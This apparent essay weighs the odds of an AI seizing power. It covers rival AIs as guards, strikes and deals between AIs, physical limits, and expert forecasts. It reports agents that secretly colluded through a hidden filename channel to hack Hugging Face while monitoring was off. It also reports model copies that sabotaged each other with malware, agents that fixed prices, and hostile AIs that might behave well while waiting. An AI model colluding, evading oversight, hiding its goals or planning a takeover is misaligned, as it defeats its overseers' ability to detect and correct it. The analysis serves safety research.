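Rival states might also attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes without argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival would then see a project to build it as a threat to its own existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. A country could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win the race themselves. If the gains were gradual, rivals would have time to build their own systems and keep up.

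Some people doubt that superintelligence would be decisive in war. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. They add that groundless fear of a first strike could still make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

The threat of sabotage makes a long, visible lead less likely to last, which supports Grilo's argument, but it offers much less protection against a short lead. In the accelerating model, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to sevenfold in five months, and a government would have to notice, be convinced and act within that time. An attack on a data centre would also achieve little if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

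### The gaps in late 2026

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first developer to automate AI research will gain an unbeatable lead. One of its examples is Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch deck, that companies with the best 2025 and 2026 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction hasn't come true yet, but it's too early to call it wrong.

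Chan and colleagues cite Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models by four months. With a nine-month doubling time, a four-month gap equals a factor of about 1.4. A gap this short is evidence for a small L and for Hanson's view that ideas spread quickly.

The leading companies also seem close to each other. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports. The Remote Labor Index shows a wider gap. In Anthropic's November results, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many of the freelance projects as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the top score had risen about 2.5-fold since July, and at that pace a twofold gap is only about three months of progress. (OpenAI has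 since released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra.)

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. This supports Kokotajlo's assumption that developers can keep their best work to themselves, and it means the true gap between these two companies and everyone else is probably larger than four months. But since both companies have such models, the report doesn't show that either is far ahead of the other.

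Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues give the figure for March as 1%. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It supports the assumption that AI contributes to its own improvement, but it doesn't show that progress has sped up to a similar degree. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain could be larger if Claude also did work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close. OpenAI is automating its research too, so the feedback isn't confined to one company.

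The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. All its authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

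If the forecast is right, the doubling time could soon get much shorter, and a decisive lead depends most on that assumption. But the forecast is about when automated researchers will arrive, and a company four months behind the leader could have its own four months later. By then, the leader would be about 1.4 times as capable as that company if capability still doubled every nine months, or about 400 times as capable if it had doubled every two weeks since the leader's automated researchers arrived.

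## What rival AI systems would do

An AI with a modest lead over each of five rivals would probably lose if all five fought it, but it might win if they stood aside or joined it. The lead an AI needs therefore depends on what its rivals do.

### Safe AIs as guards

titotal imagines 1,000 equally powerful safe AIs waiting to destroy each rogue AI as soon as it appears. Greater capability wouldn't help a rogue in that world, because the guards would be more capable too.

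Using other AIs to guard against a rogue AI works only if the guards are safe, don't all fail together and aren't much weaker than the rogue. Suppose there are 1,000 guards, and each has a 90% chance of being useless because it is hostile, fooled or switched off. If they fail independently, about 100 will still work, and the chance that none will is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. But if there is a 5% chance that one flaw disables them all, the chance that none will work is at least 5%, however many guards there are.

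A thought experiment in *the polarity problem draft* depends on the same assumption. It compares one superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned with human goals to a large population in which a tenth are aligned. The draft argues that the population would probably be better for humanity, because people would have some powerful advocates. But if every AI came from the same flawed training method, there might be a 10% chance that all of them were aligned and a 90% chance that none were. A large population would then be no safer than a single AI. Even if a tenth were aligned, the aligned AIs would be outnumbered nine to one, so they would need the others to be divided.

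Many weaker guard AIs may not be able to stop a more capable rogue AI either. If the rogue were 400 times as capable as each guard, 1,000 guards would have 2.5 times its capability only if their abilities added up. Kasparov's chess win against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves suggests that they don't always.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario with commentary, compares the advantages of aligned and misaligned AIs. Aligned AIs can expect people's support and don't have to keep a false story consistent. Misaligned AIs can break laws, cause harm and act without asking permission. In the story, the aligned AI catches up because the US government gives it far more computing power. People would have to pick the right AI to support in time.

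Even an AI that is dangerous to humans could obstruct a rival's attempt to take power. An AI with the goal of filling the universe with staplers would fail if an AI with the goal of making paperclips took over. titotal suggests that hostile AIs might join forces against whichever one came closest to winning, and even help people to stop it. This supports Grilo's view that no single AI would come out on top, but it is less reassuring for people, who would still be living among hostile AIs.

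### Would the guards act?

A recent incident gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would report or stop one another. OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test secretly cooperated to hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that they built a hidden message board out of filenames, and that one agent's justification for continuing was "peers doing it". So far there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

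The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test, so we can't tell whether an honest agent would have raised the alarm. Anderson recommends that developers always monitor an AI with a different model, ideally one from a different family. That seems sensible, since a copy of the AI may find the same excuses convincing.

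Each guard may also leave the job to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No agent could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

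The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. So a model's behaviour in one team is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

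Much of the trouble came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained the gap on the news task less well. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

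In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already found a similar pattern across 12 tasks. But neither group asked its agents to stop a hostile AI, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only one company's models. The results are a good reason to give every guard a clear job, but they don't show whether superhuman guards would do it.

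### Striking early

An AI that wants to take over may not be able to wait until it is ready, because a stronger AI with different goals might arrive first. titotal has a simple model of this dilemma. The AI must first beat humanity and then beat the other AIs, each of which has an equal chance of winning the final fight. Its overall chance is therefore

chance of beating humanity ÷ number of competing AIs

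Suppose the chance of beating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. After three years, an AI's overall chance of beating both humanity and its rivals is 8% ÷ 3.4, or about 2.4%, so the AI does better by waiting. AIs that improve more slowly have more reason to attack early. If the two growth rates are swapped, for example, the overall chance falls by a quarter each year, and the AI should attack immediately, while its chance is still 1%.

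Now take an AI that has a 10% chance of winning today. In a year it would have a 60% chance, unless something overtook it first, in which case it would have none. If q is the probability of being overtaken, waiting gives it a chance of

(1 − q) × 60%

If an AI puts the probability of being overtaken (q) above five in six, or about 83%, its chance of winning by waiting is less than 10%. It would then do better to attack now, even though it would probably lose. Nine times out of ten, people would survive the attack and learn that at least one AI was hostile.

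Failed attempts would warn people, but the risk adds up with each new attempt. Five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If each failure led people to take precautions that halved the next AI's chance, the total risk would stay below 20% however many AIs tried.

One commenter on titotal's post pointed out that an early attack would be bad news if the AI attacked because it feared stronger hostile AIs. But it could equally fear safe AIs, closer monitoring or its own next update. titotal describes a developer who replaces an AI that wants red paperclips with a version that wants blue ones. The old version has good reason to rebel, even if the new one could never conquer anything. An early attack is therefore strong evidence that the attacker expected to lose its chance, but much weaker evidence about who would have won.

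### Deals between AIs

An AI with a 10% chance of getting everything should usually prefer a guaranteed 20% share. Hostile AIs could therefore gain a lot by sharing the world or, at least at first, by pooling their knowledge against humans. titotal uses a game between two such AIs to explain why they might fail to cooperate. Each pair of numbers gives the first AI's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second AI attacks | Second AI waits |
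|---|---|---|
| **First AI attacks** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **First AI waits** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

Each AI gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 points instead of the 50 they would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. However, betraying a partner that waits gains only one point, so a two-point penalty for attacking would be enough to prevent attacks between AIs that trusted each other. An AI that expected an attack would still strike first. If striking first gave a bigger advantage, the penalty would have to be larger.

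AIs might also merge their goals. In a discussion of titotal's game, one commenter suggested that an AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue could agree to make 70% red and 30% blue, if that split matched their relative power. Another thought AIs might be able to prove their intentions to each other, which humans can't do. A third replied that two superpowers can't simply sign a contract for world peace, and that each AI would keep scheming to get the other's share. Today's AI models would struggle to prove their intentions because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, though more advanced AIs might find a way.

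The AI Futures Project scenario describes how such a deal might come about. Two misaligned AIs, one built in the US and the other in China, cooperate because neither can seize power alone. They estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over and expect an aligned American AI to overtake them soon, so they try to provoke a world war. When the US holds back, they use their weapons to bargain. They get three-quarters of outer space between them, and the aligned AI gets the rest on behalf of the US and its allies.

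At first the three AIs can't trust each other to keep the deal, so the world shuts down about 90% of its AI computing power. The three then jointly design a new AI to enforce the deal, which runs on most of the world's AI chips. This new AI comes close to being a single ruler, and it gets there by treaty, without having to get ahead of a rival. Anyone who puts single-agent takeover below 0.001% has to rule out that route as well. The scenario is fictional, and Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, found the pace of events a little too fast and too optimistic.

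Some AIs already collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents set prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Price-fixing is an easy form of collusion, though, because everyone can see straight away when someone cheats. AIs plotting against humanity would have to hide their actions from people, which would also make it harder for them to check on each other.

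Agents that work for different people often coordinate badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which users competed for something scarce, such as computing time or clinic appointments. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget and the agents ran on Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. The team achieved 30%, or 7% if its members couldn't communicate. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the proportion of teams that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

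If stronger AIs had the same weakness, an AI whose copies all followed one plan would have an advantage over a loose alliance of rivals. Hostile AIs would also find it harder to combine against people. But the weakness may be easy to fix. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Better models may also coordinate better without any help. When Anthropic gave each of four agents only some of the facts needed for a decision, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. Because one model did so much better than the others, we can't use these experiments to predict how well superintelligent AIs would cooperate.

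### Shared training and shared faults

Companies train their AIs on similar text with similar methods, so rival AIs might end up with similar goals. If two AIs were pursuing the same future for the world, they could work together without a treaty. But even copies of one model work against each other when people give them conflicting instructions.

Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Even though they were copies of the same model, they sabotaged one another, sometimes with malware that copied itself. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though often only after one copy had locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

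Shared faults look more likely than shared goals. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work exactly the same name. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that saw the same record of an earlier success all chose the same option in each of 24 trials, so they got less work done than they could have.

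Using AIs from different companies as guards may help only partly. A trick that let a rogue AI fool one guard might fool many of the others, even those from another company. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a warning sent to every agent kept them off the emptier road. Two other model families also leaned towards avoiding it, though none of their runs met the study's full criterion for the effect. People might equally find a trick that worked on a whole alliance of hostile AIs.

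### Losing power without a single winner

Humans could also lose power without any AI attacking them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, argued this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last few centuries because they needed them to work and fight. Once AI can do both more cheaply, that reason disappears, even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

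Wiblin objected that if people own the AIs, they will get the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Life might be good for a long time, with cheap goods and better services, but the danger would come when land or energy ran short. A family's acre could then support perhaps millions of digital minds, and keeping it for a few humans might seem selfish.

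Politicians would rely more and more on AI advisers. Voters could elect candidates who promised to keep humans in charge, but Duvenaud expects competition between countries to stop governments from keeping that promise. Millions of people without jobs would have time to protest, and governments that no longer needed their work might restrict their freedom.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that humans would lose power once their work was no longer needed. Rich countries already support millions of pensioners who no longer work, although pensioners vote and have working relatives. Duvenaud admits to having no decisive argument that humans would fail to keep a small share of the wealth forever. Because the economy would be enormous, even a small share could make people very comfortable, though they could still have lost control.

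Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. The estimate covers more than extinction or gradual displacement alone. The future Duvenaud considers most likely starts with some gradual displacement, followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. Someone could accept both the 70–80% estimate and Grilo's 0.001% for single-agent takeover, because a low probability for one route to disaster doesn't limit the probability of the others.

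Humans could also go extinct without one AI taking all power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and illustrates each class with a story. An event that fits more than one class goes in the first that applies.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
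|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farms, and most people starve. |
| States | Automated drone forces answer each crossing of a "red line" with a larger attack, until there is a world war that human leaders can't stop. |
| Institutions | A robotics company caught up in a war between such companies and governments releases deadly germs, after vaccinating its own staff. |
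| Individuals | Terrorists and their AIs rehearse an attack on humanity in a simulated world until the plan works, then carry it out. |
| AI itself | A social media AI gets an employee to steal a more general AI. The two rule together with human allies, and the AIs later use living things, including people, as raw material. |

Critch and Tsimerman chose the stories and give no probabilities, so we can't infer from them that a single winner is unlikely. A lone AI that took over and then killed everyone would belong in the last row. Grilo's bound covers only that row, because the first four don't require any AI to be more powerful than its rivals.

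## Whether greater intelligence brings control of the physical world

An AI more intelligent than every human and every other AI would still be a program running on hardware that people own, power and repair. To rule, it would need control of soldiers, factories and power stations. Sceptics doubt that intelligence alone could give it that control, and several of their reasons would hold even if the AI had no serious rivals.

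### How much intelligence is worth

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that human power comes mostly from society, not from individual minds. She compares a Stone Age genius with an average American today. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The American can do this without being cleverer because they can draw on the discoveries of millions of people and trade with a whole economy.

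We shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than one person to match what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. This is a good argument that a lone genius couldn't match a society, but an AI with 100,000 copies is more like a society than like von Neumann. Grace accepts that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating.

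She also allows an exception for achievements that depend on the few best people in a field, where an AI only has to beat those few to overtake all of humanity. Mathematics is one such field, which is one reason AI could surpass human mathematicians long before it could outproduce a country.

Even within one society, intelligence doesn't seem to bring much power. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Power also depends on money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and an AI may have none of these. It can't vote, its owner collects what it earns, and people have good reason not to trust it.

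One objection is that humans are all about equally clever, so comparing them can't show what a much larger gap would do. Grace answers that human abilities vary a lot in chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst. A player with that lead should score about 99.999% of the points. High intelligence brings a far smaller advantage in ordinary life, so its effect there must differ from its effect in chess. But everyone in the income figures lives under laws that stop clever people from simply taking what they want, and an AI might not obey those laws.

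Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence make it hard to reason clearly about advanced AI.

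Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why they expect capability to turn into power slowly. A new ability has little effect until a company builds it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Many of the limits on AI are external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

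This argument is strongest for AI that people choose to adopt. Regulations and old habits slow down a company, but an AI trying to seize power wouldn't seek regulatory approval. It would still face the physical limits, as well as people with their own AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. How much those tools would help depends on how far they lag behind the attacking AI. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

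They also think humans are already close to the best possible performance in most tasks. Narayanan writes in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that "most tasks aren't like chess". They made a testable prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander checked the forecasting half of the prediction in July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for people and AIs, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Alexander judged the best AIs and the best people too close to rank, with AIs perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. These results fit the prediction so far. But AI forecasts had been improving steadily, and if they become much better than human forecasts,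 the case for a ceiling on persuasion will look weaker too. Alexander expected a clear answer within two years.

### The limits of prediction

The weather is hard to forecast far ahead because it is chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start grow into large ones. According to *Long range subjective probability*, an article on how far ahead experts can predict, tiny errors in the data fed to a weather model cause large changes in its output within weeks.

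Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every d days. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, the forecast is useful for

d × log₂(E/e) days

If d, the time a forecast error takes to double, is two days (a made-up figure), measuring today's weather twice as accurately adds only two days of useful forecast. Measuring it 1,000 times as accurately adds about 20. Better measurement always helps, but every two extra days require doubling the accuracy again.

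A better model can also give earlier warning, but the gain is limited. If a new AI made three-day hurricane forecasts as good as the old two-day ones, people would have one extra day of warning, which could save lives. Wars and elections may be even harder to forecast than hurricanes, because people change their behaviour when they learn of a forecast.

An AI wouldn't need to foresee everything. A chess program picks moves that work against many replies and recalculates after each one, without predicting the whole game. An AI could similarly collect money and allies, which are useful in almost any future. But a plan is less likely to succeed if it has many steps that all have to work the first time. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan has a 36% chance. An AI that has to stay hidden can't always retry a failed step.

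### Money, persuasion and hacking

Money could buy much of what an AI needed, including servers, equipment and people's work, and many sellers wouldn't ask who the buyer was. Alexander met a founder whose forecasting AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events. The founder said the AI couldn't keep up that rate, which would have brought in more than $100 billion in another seven months, because it had already taken most of the easy profits and similar AIs were competing for the rest. A bigger fortune would have to come from bigger markets, where it would be harder to hide, and banks and courts could freeze it.

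Persuasion could get round that problem, because an AI with enough human followers wouldn't need to own anything. Dictators rely on other people to arrest their opponents, and an AI that could talk privately to millions of people would need to persuade only a small fraction of them, if those people had the right jobs. But its targets would also hear from governments, friends and other AIs. Grace imagines a world of very persuasive AIs that gain little power because everyone knows what they want. That protection would fail if people didn't realise they were talking to an AI, or if it asked only for favours that seemed harmless.

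An AI could hack into equipment without anyone's consent, and so much equipment is connected to computers that a skilled enough AI could disrupt a country from a data centre. That disruption would not by itself give the AI control, however. By breaking into a power company's network, it could perhaps cause a blackout, but it would still need engineers to keep the electricity flowing afterwards. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and they can disconnect machines from the network.

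Hacking is also where AI's recent behavior is most worrying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

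Five months later, in July, the OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face. Wright (2026) writes in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* that the intrusion showed how agents with a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous sub-goals and try to hide what they did.

A panel of 40 experts set up by the United Nations studied the Hugging Face case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. The intrusion gave the agents no lasting control of anything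 physical, so it is much better evidence that an AI might attempt a break-in than that a break-in could lead to a takeover.

### Weapons, inventions and robots

An AI with strong enough weapons wouldn't have to persuade or pay anyone, but several countries have nuclear weapons, and it would have to survive their response. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post on how one actor might dominate the world, explains that a successful attack must leave the victim unwilling to retaliate, unable to retaliate, or unable to do damage that matters to the attacker. An AI might not care if its enemies destroyed a city, which would make it harder to deter than a government. But it would care about its data centres, which are large, fragile and hard to move.

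An AI would also have trouble building an arsenal. A state can frighten its enemies by displaying a new weapon, but if people discovered that an AI had secretly built a swarm of drones, they would try to destroy the drones and shut down the AI. It would therefore have to build and test its weapons in secret, or get a government to build weapons and then take control of them. The second route looks easier, especially if armies come to rely on AI to run their equipment.

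New technology might give an AI a weapon that nobody could counter. According to the blog post, the first dangerous inventions will probably be ones that people already think possible, since those should be the easiest to reach. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. Defenders would then have some idea of what to prepare for, though they might still lack a defence against such a weapon.

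Designing a weapon is also only part of the work. About nine-tenths of the money for the Manhattan Project went on building plants and producing the uranium and plutonium. An AI that did all the thinking for free would have cut the cost by at most about a tenth, unless it also found a cheaper way to make the material. A superintelligence might well find one, but it would have to run experiments to check, and some experiments can't be hurried.

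Factories and robots matter most in the long run, because an AI that could use them to mine metals, make chips and repair its own machines could keep growing without human help. Today's robots are a long way from that. Even a fairly reliable robot would leave people plenty to do. For example, a robot that packed car parts correctly 96% of the time would leave people 400 mistakes to fix each day on a line handling 10,000 parts a day.

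But a robot that notices its mistakes can try again. If the second attempt were just as likely to succeed and the first had done no damage, only 16 of the 400 mistakes would remain. The number of different jobs is a harder obstacle to overcome. A chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, and an AI would have to automate each supplier, replace it or keep its workers working.

### The Spanish conquests

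Joshua Fox, commenting on KatjaGrace's guide, offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Fox argued that this wasn't a fluke, since it happened twice. If a small difference in technology could make such conquests possible, a superintelligence might not need an army of its own.

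Other commenters pointed out that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Many local people with grievances joined them, wrongly expecting to benefit, and the Spaniards also took rulers hostage. Cortés fled the Aztec capital with heavy losses in 1520. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés captured the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from the Aztecs' enemies. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after a civil war, which an epidemic had probably helped to start by killing the previous Inca ruler.

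Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have help from malcontents too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge by the end. The analogy is most useful for showing that a small force can defeat a much larger society by exploiting its divisions, and people today are divided. An AI also wouldn't catch human diseases, but we can't assume that a plague would help it.

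The comparison is weaker as evidence that superior technology is enough. Fox counted two successes, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of those who went inland made it back. Inca resistance lasted until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro captured the emperor. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. And the Spanish crown soon removed Cortés as governor, which it could do because his men, ships and legal authority all depended on it. An AI whose computers depend on people could lose power in the same way.

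### RAND's study of extinction

The research organisation RAND examined a more extreme outcome, human extinction, in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to.

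RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the radiation and the nuclear winter. The report considers extinction by disease plausible but very difficult to bring about. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, but industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could, if an AI got people to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of them and nobody stopped it.

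In each case, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the means to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer calls extinction immensely challenging to bring about but not absurd. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present but could do great damage if people gave it the goal, access and authority.

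The study usefully identifies the obstacles to causing human extinction, but it tells us less about takeover, because an AI could rule people without killing everyone. Nuclear weapons could force governments to surrender even if they couldn't cause extinction, and an AI that kept people working wouldn't need to be able to survive without them.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once humans had lost control, an AI would have no need to hurry and could get people to do the killing for it. Survivors in remote places would be a much smaller obstacle, because the AI could look for them over centuries. This argument is convincing if the AI's control is already secure, but it doesn't explain how the AI would get that control, which is what most sceptics doubt.

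### Why an AI might wait

An AI that killed or drove away the people who run power plants would soon lose its electricity. It could do without people only if its computers could run without human help for longer than it would need to build machines that could do all the necessary work. At present, most data centres could probably run without help for only days, while building those machines would take many years. A hostile AI that understood this would have good reason to leave people alone for now, or to try to rule them while they kept working.

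Automation raises S and lowers R. Robots that can maintain a power station keep the computers running longer, and robots that can build other robots shorten the time to independence. Companies are likely to develop both kinds of robot to save money, so an AI could wait for people to remove the obstacle.

Grace's comparison with corporations depends on the same obstacle. Companies seek power, pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual can, yet hardly anyone expects one to destroy humanity. Grace argues that anyone predicting AI doom has to explain why AIs would be different. One possible explanation is that a company consists of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or resign. An AI would be under some of the same restraint only while it still needed human workers.

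An AI that tried to take power early because it feared being overtaken would still need people, and would have to control them through threats or bargains. Its position would be weak, because workers who could switch off the electricity could threaten it in return.

If an AI has reason to wait, its good behaviour in the meantime tells us little about its goals. Say people give an AI a 10% chance of being hostile, a hostile AI would have a 95% chance of behaving well for a year because it was waiting, and a safe AI would always behave well. After a good year, the chance that it is hostile is

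(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5%

A whole year without trouble would have lowered the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

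## What forecasters, researchers and company leaders estimate

No AI has ever taken power from humanity, so the published probabilities are judgements by people and, more recently, by AI models. Even without Grilo's very low figures, estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from 0.38% by 2100 to 70% within three years. This range reflects both real disagreement and differences in the questions.

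### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote one of the Institute's accounts of it, 169 forecasters took part. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions on questions settled within about two years. The other 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Both groups estimated the chances of various disasters, discussed them in teams and could earn bonuses for persuading each other.

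The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates from a forecasting tournament for disasters from any cause by 2100. The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, more than a third of their estimate for extinction from any cause. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate for AI near 3%. This must be the experts' figure, and it is about eight times the superforecasters'.

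The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, despite the bonuses. Those who gave high probabilities to disasters from AI tended to do the same for disease and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is and had little to do with AI.

### Why two opposed groups stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

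A sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which was more than 160 times the sceptics' final figure. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't why they changed their estimates.

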